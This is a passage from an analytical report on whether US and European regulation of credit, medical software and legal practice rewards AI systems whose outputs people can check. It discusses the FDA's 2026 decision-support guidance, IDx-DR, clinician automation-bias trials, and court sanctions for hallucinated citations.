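In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB warned lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. This removed a strict official reading of the law, but lenders still have a duty to give reasons because it is in the Act, which an agency can't repeal.

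The bureau then amended Regulation B. The CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes three changes. The final rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever its intentions. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The official notice, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists the same three subjects and gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. None of the changes concerns the reasons for a refusal, so the duty to give them appears to be intact. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, but those reports go to the bureau, not to applicants.

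The loss of the effects test may still weaken demand for models that people can examine. McBurnett and colleagues list assessing fair lending among the main uses of model explanations in the United States, along with giving reasons for refusal and alerting people to problems in a credit file. A lender that faces less liability for unequal results has less to gain from learning which inputs cause them.

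That part of the law is in dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the bureau on 27 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments will continue until January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The amended rule was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). If either group of plaintiffs wins, the effects test would return, but the duty to give reasons wouldn't change.

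Bank supervisors apply a different pressure because they care whether a bank's models could lose it money. From 2011 the main US text was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

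Under the new guidance, complexity is a source of risk, but banks don't have to avoid complex models. A bank can check whether a model is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that isn't practical, the Federal Reserve suggests other assessments, such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore validate an unrestricted model without explaining it, by comparing its results with those of another model. Banks that buy a model should try to understand its design and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

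SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that write text or carry out tasks for themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies leave banks to decide on suitable controls through their ordinary governance. The exclusion does not affect Regulation B, so a lender that used a language model to decide which applicants to refuse would still have to name the factors the model actually used. A language model's explanation of its own reasoning may not reliably identify those factors.

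European supervisors expect more. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending require institutions to understand the models they use. This requirement is separate from applicants' right under European Union law to an explanation of their credit score. The European Central Bank's revised *Guide to internal models* (2025) asks banks that use machine learning to calculate their capital requirements to keep the models explainable and to show that better performance justifies any added complexity. Banks may therefore have to forgo small gains in performance to keep their models simpler.

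The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, is more willing to let banks use models that are hard to explain. Its paper *Managing explanations* (2025) suggests that supervisors could accept a model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. The paper also warns that explanation techniques such as SHAP can be inaccurate and unstable, which might be a reason to prefer restricted models.

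## Medicine: lighter regulation for software whose reasoning a clinician can review

American law requires lenders to explain a refusal, but it gives developers of medical software an incentive, not an obligation, to make the basis of a program's recommendations reviewable. If a health professional can independently review that basis, and the program meets three other criteria, it is not legally a medical device. Its developer can then sell it without the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, may require before a device goes on sale.

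Congress created this exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exemption comes closer than credit law to rewarding legibility, because it favors software that lets users judge its advice for themselves. How much legibility it encourages depends on how the FDA interprets the criteria, and the agency loosened its interpretation in January 2026.

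### The four criteria

The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or published studies and treatment guidelines.
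3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion depends only on the type of data. A program that suggests follow-up tests based on a radiologist's written report can meet it, but a program that reads the scan itself is a device, however well it explains its findings. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. The exemption therefore does not cover image-reading software, which often uses neural networks whose workings are especially hard to follow.

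The FDA has read the third criterion narrowly. Software can meet it by listing treatment options, which the FDA considers a recommendation, but not by giving a single specific answer, which it considers a directive. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. In its earlier guidance, the FDA (2022) warned that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer without looking further, and it treated a risk score for a disease as a single answer too.

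### What the fourth criterion requires, and what changed in 2026

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state its purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected.

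Most of this information is the same for every patient and can go on a label. Only the patient-specific part helps a doctor decide whether a particular recommendation is right. A doctor who learns that a program performed well in a study of 5,000 people has good reason to trust it in general, but can't tell from the study which of its answers are wrong.

The agency issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The main changes were as follows.

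| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | Same leniency, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth |
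| How the software reaches its recommendations | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| Background information | Inputs, algorithm logic or methods, datasets and validation | "Underlying sources" |

The last two rows appear to weaken the demand for an account of the software's reasoning. However, the FDA kept its separate recommendations on inputs, data and validation, and added that the description should be enough for the user to understand the basis of the software's recommendation. At the FDA's town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the recommendations on the fourth criterion had not fundamentally changed. That seems fair for the list as a whole, though developers now have more room to say little about an algorithm's logic.

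The looser policy on single answers matters more commercially. Under the new policy, a program can estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and return one number. A program that predicts the same event within the next 24 hours remains subject to device rules because a clinician may have no time to review its basis. Officials said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction is disqualified for this reason. The guidance gives examples of when only one option is clinically appropriate, but no general test. The agency also dropped its earlier warning that single answers encourage automation bias.

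According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate's health committee had pressed for a looser reading and argued that some of the FDA's 2022 conditions had no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. All four criteria are in the Act, so new guidance cannot remove the fourth, but a later administration could tighten or loosen the FDA's reading of it just as quickly.

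### What the exemption is worth to a developer

The exemption saves a developer the cost of device regulation. The FDA's standard fee for a De Novo request, the route for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, was about $162,000 in fiscal year 2025. Clinical studies and months of delay can cost far more. A device maker may also need to go back to the FDA before making significant changes to its product, which is a heavy burden for a company that updates a language model every few months.

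This is a saving per product, whereas the legibility tax falls on every answer. Call the total saving R and the number of answers the product gives in its lifetime N, so that the exemption is worth R/N per answer. In the earlier break-even example, the legible model was worth 0.2V − 0.1L less per answer than the one trained only for correctness, where V is the value of a correct answer and L the loss from an uncaught error. If only the legible model qualifies for the exemption, it is the better product overall when

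R/N > 0.2V − 0.1L.

Suppose that an uncaught error costs as much as a correct answer is worth (L = V) and that the exemption saves $5 million. Both assumptions are invented. Over 10 million answers, the exemption saves 50 cents per answer, which covers the tax if a correct answer is worth less than $5. Over 100 million answers, it saves 5 cents per answer, which covers the tax only if a correct answer is worth less than 50 cents. The exemption is therefore a stronger incentive for the maker of a small specialist product than for the maker of a popular one, who can spread the cost of device review across far more answers.

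The incentive also depends on the FDA's willingness to challenge developers who claim the exemption wrongly. Developers can ask the agency for a ruling, but usually judge for themselves whether they qualify. The guidance isn't binding, and it mentions only that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software allows independent review. An FDA official said at the town hall that the agency had no specific recommendations for how to design such tests, but might request the results if it doubted that a product qualified. So nobody routinely measures the share of wrong answers that the clinician catches, which is the quantity that matters most in the break-even formula.

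### Checkable reasoning or displayed sources

Two of the FDA's examples show what information the fourth criterion can encourage developers to provide. In the first, a program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies if it explains how its developers selected the studies, supplies the full reports with a summary of each study's strength, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. In the second, a program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the closest matches, so the FDA treats it as a device.

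An oncologist can check the chemotherapy program's reasoning. If the program ranks a drug first because of a trial in patients under 50 and the patient is 78, the oncologist can find the mismatch by opening the report. The program's output is legible in the strict sense, though checking it takes some reading time.

A third example is a statistical model, so the clinician has no study to consult. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It doesn't qualify for lighter regulation because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, show whether the training and validation data were independent, or show the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendation. The developer could meet the last requirement with a list of variables, much like the reason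 codes on a credit refusal, but that list wouldn't show a doctor whether the recommendation was correct.

None of these examples requires a simpler model. The FDA asks for background information "regardless of the complexity of the software", and machine learning is one of the approaches a developer may describe. Officials confirmed at the town hall that a program built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Developers can attempt this most cheaply by leaving the model unchanged and having the product retrieve and link to published studies.

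OpenEvidence, an assistant that is free for American health professionals, answers clinical questions in prose and links to the literature. It isn't clear that the company relies on the exemption. In 2025 the notice on its website called the product "an experimental technology demonstrator" that doesn't provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. That reads more like a denial that the product practises medicine than a claim to meet the four criteria. OpenEvidence is therefore a useful test of what the exemption would reward, but it doesn't show that anyone designed a model to qualify for it.

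A doctor might ask such a product which drug to give a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and get an answer that cites a trial. If the doctor opens the link and sees that the trial excluded pregnant women, they can reject the answer. But nothing on the screen would show them that the product had overlooked a better trial. The link also doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the trial, because a developer can have software find a supporting paper after the model has written the answer.

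Links can also lead to sources that don't support the sentence they follow. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked the sources that general-purpose chatbots gave for medical answers. When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, searched the web, about 30% of its individual statements weren't supported by the cited source, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported. Newer or specialised products may do much better. But a doctor who sees a citation and doesn't open it gains confidence without checking anything. The fourth criterion doesn't guard against this, because the FDA simply assumes that the user has enough time and training.

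Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026) that safety research must keep pace with deployment now that the agency's revised guidance has relaxed key device requirements. Their concern follows from the exemption, which relies on clinicians rather than the regulator to check the software, and so protects patients only if clinicians do check.

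### Model cards for software in health records

In a second federal rule, the health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, asked for information about predictive models but offered no relief from device law. The office certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but as Healthcare Dive explains, certified products qualify for incentives in federal programmes and gain other competitive benefits.

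Under this rule, known as HTI-1, developers that supply predictive tools with certified software must disclose detailed "source attributes", often called a model card. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* describes the purpose as letting healthcare organisations see how developers built, trained and validated the tools. A hospital could learn from the card, for example, that the developer trained a sepsis predictor on patients quite unlike the hospital's. But the card doesn't help a nurse judge a particular alert, and a developer can comply without changing the model, so the rule creates demand for documentation of the model rather than for legible output.

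The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, and the office proposed removing it before the end of the year. MedCity News (2025) reports that the proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office wants to drop model cards because they lack demonstrated clinical utility and because the White House prefers to deregulate AI. The first reason deserves some scepticism, because the cards had been required for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate their utility. Still, if hospitals had found the cards valuable, one might expect them to have said so loudly.

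Mondaq's *HTI-5* gave 27 February 2026 as the closing date for comments. In late August, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described the rule as a proposal. The disclosure duty remains in force until the office issues a final rule, and Drummond Group has advised developers not to remove their model cards early. But a developer deciding today whether to invest in better disclosure would be unwise to count on the duty lasting.

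### IDx-DR: a diagnosis built from visible lesions

Neither rule explains the best-known case of a medical AI company choosing a more interpretable design. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Because it analyses photographs, it fails the first criterion and could not have qualified for the exemption.

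A specialist diagnoses the disease by finding particular lesions, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. IDx-DR works similarly. Separate detectors, many of them neural networks, look for each kind of lesion, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a decision. An end-to-end network instead learns which features matter by training on whole photographs labelled "diseased" or "healthy".

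Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, preferred the lesion-based design partly because engineers and regulators can test each detector against something doctors already recognise. He also expected it to fail less erratically. *Susceptibility to Misdiagnosis of Adversarial Images by Deep Learning Based Retinal Image Analysis Algorithms* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018), by a team with ties to the company, tested this with small, deliberately misleading changes to retinal photographs. The changes fooled an end-to-end network more easily than a lesion-based system. Such tampering is unlikely in a clinic, but the result suggests that the end-to-end network relied on features that had little to do with the disease.

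*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. At ten primary-care sites, staff without experience of eye photography operated the camera. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from wider photographs and a scan of the retina, so the system was compared with experts who had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The targets, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 to give a result without a specialist's interpretation.

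Both kinds of system have been tested on Messidor-2, a public collection of retinal photographs, which allows an estimate of how much accuracy the lesion-based design loses. In 2016, Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the IDx algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 87.0%. The same year, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google reported 96.1% and 93.9% for an end-to-end network. At nearly the same sensitivity, the lesion-based system raised about seven more false alarms per 100 healthy cases.

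This looks like a legibility tax, but some of the gap may come from the data. The two teams used different experts to decide which photographs showed disease, and Google trained its network on about 128,000 images. Google's system also performed well outside the laboratory. In a study of more than 7,600 patients in Thailand, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) measured a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. They were looking for sight-threatening disease, a more severe condition than the one in the IDx-DR trial, so those figures don't show that Google's system is better either.

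In normal use, IDx-DR tells the clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or test again in a year. It doesn't give the primary-care doctor reasons for the result, and the doctor couldn't easily judge whether a red dot was a bleeding vessel anyway. The interpretable design helped the people who built and assessed the system. It may well have made the first authorisation easier, but the FDA did not require it of competitors. The agency authorised EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022 after trials that measured the accuracy of their results.

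The wider market for image-reading AI follows the same pattern. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Many of these products mark a suspicious area or move an urgent scan to the front of the queue without giving reasons. A mark still helps with checking, because it lets a radiologist look at the right place and form an opinion. Clairity Breast, authorised in 2025, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary mammogram, and a radiologist can't confirm that estimate by looking at the image. Its developer had to show that the estimates were accurate across many women.

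### Whether validated accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defends this way of regulating in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for the better part of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because trials show that they work. Its theories about mechanisms, meanwhile, have often been incomplete or wrong. London concludes that regulators should demand careful evidence of a system's accuracy for a defined use, and that insisting on interpretability could cost patients a more accurate diagnosis. (Members of the public on citizens' juries have tended to agree with him about medicine.)

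Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the technical side in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They mainly criticise heatmaps, which are post-hoc explanations that colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network. A heatmap over a chest X-ray may highlight the area where a doctor would look for pneumonia, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or a quirk of the scanner. Readers have to guess, and they usually assume the network had a good reason. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on data from other hospitals as well as the developer's own, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

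A well-known case from the 1990s complicates this argument. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a system that used the pattern to send them home could have killed them.

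The team suspected that the neural network had learned the same thing and might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, accepting a very large legibility tax that no statute required. Testing on held-out records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial in which the model's predictions determined who went home would have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk.

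London's aspirin comparison is weaker here, since drug trials measure what happens when doctors use the drug, while developers often test predictive models only against old records. The reply also has limits, because the researchers needed a model that its developers could inspect before release, not one whose predictions a doctor could follow at the bedside. By 2015, choosing a readable model also meant giving up less accuracy. Caruana and colleagues built a newer readable model on pneumonia data that ranked patients slightly better than a random forest, a strong unrestricted method. The new model again revealed the asthma pattern, which a developer could then remove.

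Validation has to be repeated in each setting. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven automated retinopathy systems on photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. A hospital that relied on a published accuracy figure could have bought a very poor system, and an explanation with each result would hardly have helped it find out.

### What clinicians do with explained advice

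The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure with chest X-rays. Without AI advice, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap meant to explain it. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

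On these figures, explanations prevented at most about a fifth of the harm from bad advice, far below the 90% catch rate in the break-even example. Fok and Weld's review of earlier studies would lead us to expect this result, because a heatmap doesn't let the reader verify a diagnosis. The result is a reason against paying for heatmaps, but it doesn't show what clinicians would do with evidence they could check.

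Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a better kind of explanation in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system pointed to the features that dermatologists themselves use, such as an irregular network of pigment, and showed where each appeared on the skin. Across 116 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with plain AI advice and 73.2% with the explanations. The explanations didn't clearly improve accuracy over plain advice, but they did increase the dermatologists' confidence and trust. A vendor may therefore benefit from adding explanations that make customers more confident, even if those customers decide no better, so commercial demand for explanations isn't necessarily demand for fewer errors.

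A more recent trial used written advice from a language model, which is closer to what an exempt product might provide. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. One group received correct recommendations from ChatGPT for six cases. The other group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and its diagnostic scores were 14 points lower after adjustment. The doctors were free to disregard the advice and consult other sources. The trial was small and hadn't been peer reviewed, and it didn't compare advice with and without checkable evidence.

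A trial designed like Jabbour's, with a known share of wrong recommendations and with linked studies instead of heatmaps, would measure how many errors clinicians catch when software meets the fourth criterion. The FDA doesn't require developers to run such a trial before they claim the exemption.

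## Legal research tools: linked sources and the penalty for invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American court vouches for the law in it, and a judge can punish the lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist, even if the citation has no other effect. By contrast, a doctor who doesn't open a link in a medical program faces no penalty unless a patient comes to harm. The risk of punishment raises L, the cost of an uncaught error in the break-even formula, for the lawyer who buys and uses the research tool.

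### Sanctions and the duty to read

The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

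By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that analysed it. Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Lawyers account for 587, and their share of the cases is recent. The years 2023 and 2024 together produced 18 of these entries, while 2025 produced 207 and the part of 2026 up to that date another 361. Only 158 of the 587 record a penalty or fee award of more than $1, and the median of those is $3,000. Some entries are only warnings. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain unnoticed errors, so lawyers can't use the database to work out how likely a sanction is.

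The worst outcomes are far more expensive, with the largest sum for an American lawyer in the database at about $110,000. In a New York trademark case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, one brief cited 60 cases, 14 of them invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

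Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* attributes the largest awards to the fact that opposing lawyers have learned to claim for the time they spend contesting filings with fake citations. Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to spot their opponents' fake citations, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. Opposing lawyers therefore have a motive and some duty to check, which people reading a doctor's notes rarely have.

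Lawyers' duty to verify what they file predates generative AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry before a lawyer signs a filing, and the federal appeals court in New York held in Park v. Kim (2024) that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which is advisory, applies the professional duties of competence and candour to generative AI. It allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, and accepts that a tool built for legal work may need less. *AI in Litigation*, by Medeiros and Ross, explains that a new, stricter California statute requires lawyers to personally verify every citation in a court filing from January 2027.

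These rules require lawyers to check whatever a research tool produces, but they don't require the tool to produce checkable answers. A vendor therefore benefits from the duty only by making checking less work. Lawyers who use a more accurate tool must still read the cases, although they should have fewer bad citations to replace.

### How a research tool links an answer to its sources

Tools sold to lawyers mostly use retrieval-augmented generation. If a lawyer asks whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit to pay for ordinary wear, the software first finds documents on the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them.

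1. The software turns the question into one or more searches, perhaps adding the state and related terms such as "security deposit" and "normal deterioration".
2. It searches a collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Besides matching words, it usually compares passages by meaning, using lists of numbers that are similar for passages about similar things.
3. It ranks the results and places the best passages in the model's input along with the question.
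4. The model drafts an answer and marks which passage supports each statement.
5. The software turns the marks into links. It may also consult a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case, and show a warning beside the link.

A citation can go wrong in three ways, which call for different checks. One is that the model invents a case, typically by writing a plausible name from memory. Software can catch nearly all of these errors by rejecting any citation that doesn't match a document in the collection.

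The case may exist but not support the statement. Perhaps it allowed the landlord to keep the deposit because the tenant had broken a window, and the model missed the distinction. The link will still work, and only someone who reads the passage will notice the error. Courts punish this error too. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which lead counsel argued that the brief contained only one false citation among 58. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The court sanctioned the firm $50,000 and the lawyer $10,000.

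Finally, the case may have supported the statement until a higher court overruled it or the legislature changed the statute. Even a careful reader of the original opinion would miss this, because the evidence is in a later document. A citator helps, but it usually flags the whole case. A decision can be bad law on deposits and still good law on eviction, so the lawyer must find out which part the flag concerns.

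Linking therefore removes the easiest error to detect and makes the second error quicker to check, but it can't reveal a relevant case that the search missed.

### The Stanford test and the tests that followed

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal publishers, introduced AI research tools after Mata, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* In spring 2024 they put just over 200 questions, fixed in advance, to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. Some were ordinary research questions. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, concerned a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise.

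The researchers marked an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly supported. Refusals and answers without adequate support counted as incomplete.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
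| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

The errors were mostly subtler than those in Mata. Westlaw's tool described a provision that doesn't exist in the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case that established it in 2022.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its links lead to real documents, not that its answers would be perfect. That is a fair reading of its slogan, though a customer could easily have taken the slogan to promise more. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, showed about 90% accuracy. It also objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law, a library of practical guidance, on questions better suited to Westlaw. The researchers had asked for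 access to the Westlaw tool, but the company initially refused, so they added it only after the company agreed. Some of their questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates probably overstate what a lawyer would see in routine work. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

These results are for products from 2024. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a newer comparison in its *Vals Legal AI Report* in October 2025. It gave about 200 research questions to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without AI. All four systems were about 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so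 the test can't show whether their tools have improved.

Court records show that paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the risk. In Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court that they had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The court warned that even tools from trusted suppliers can make errors. Charlotin lists a $1,001 fine that month in another case involving CoCounsel. Courts name a tool in only 117 of the entries for American lawyers, and by Vaquill's count roughly 30 to 40 of those involve a legal product. We can't convert these numbers into error rates without knowing how many lawyers use each tool.

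### Whether anyone gave up accuracy for the links

In the Stanford figures, Lexis+ AI was more accurate than GPT-4 and hallucinated less, so a lawyer who chose it for its links gave up no accuracy. Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned or can't reliably reproduce, such as a court decision from last month, so linked sources can be a by-product of something customers want anyway. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may have used different underlying models and instructions.

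Practical Law is a better candidate for a real tradeoff between accurate answers and fewer hallucinations. Per 100 questions, it produced about 26 fewer hallucinations than GPT-4, but also about 29 fewer accurate answers because it had only a narrow library to draw on. If the lawyer caught none of the errors, that exchange would be worthwhile only when an error did more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Many lawyers would accept that, but they didn't need to while Lexis+ AI gave more right answers than Practical Law with no more hallucinations.

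*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made students faster on most tasks. Only o1-preview clearly deepened their legal analysis, but it also introduced some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working unaided. The two tools ran on different models, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, but the results are consistent with retrieval keeping a tool close to its documents and limiting how freely it reasons about them.

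Retrieved documents can also make a model overconfident. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. With no documents, Gemma, a small Google model, often declined to answer, so it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly. With insufficient documents, it answered 66.1% wrongly. The larger models tested often answered correctly even from insufficient documents, so a strict rule against answering without full support would also discard some correct answers.

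Nobody seems to have given one model the same legal questions and documents and varied only whether it may go beyond the documents. That experiment would settle the matter for legal work. The existing evidence suggests that linking sources has little downside, while forbidding a model to say anything its sources don't fully support may have a large one.

### Citation features sold by model developers

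Developers of general-purpose models now sell links to sources as a standard feature. Anthropic's Citations, released in January 2025, divides a customer's documents into sentences and links each claim in the answer to the sentences it is based on. The software copies the quoted text from the document, so the model can't misquote it. OpenAI's web search tool and Google's search grounding similarly return the addresses of web pages and identify which parts of the answer each page supports.

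Anthropic says that Citations slightly increases the amount of text the model has to read, and it doesn't charge for the quoted text as output. In Leike's terms, the extra computing is a small tax. Anthropic also reported that the feature found relevant passages up to 15% better than most customers' own setups, but that figure comes from its internal tests. Even a valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. GPT-4o often cited medical references that didn't support its claims, and users may prefer an answer with citations even when the citations don't support it.

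Developers have also trained the models themselves to cite sources. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT to search the web and collect references so that human graders could judge its answers more easily during training. DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022) to support its answers with exact quotations. Graders considered 80% of its answers to factual questions plausible and well supported, rising to 90% when it declined the third of questions it was least sure about. Both systems predate Mata, so sanctions can't explain why developers first trained models to cite, though they may have enlarged the market for linked citations.

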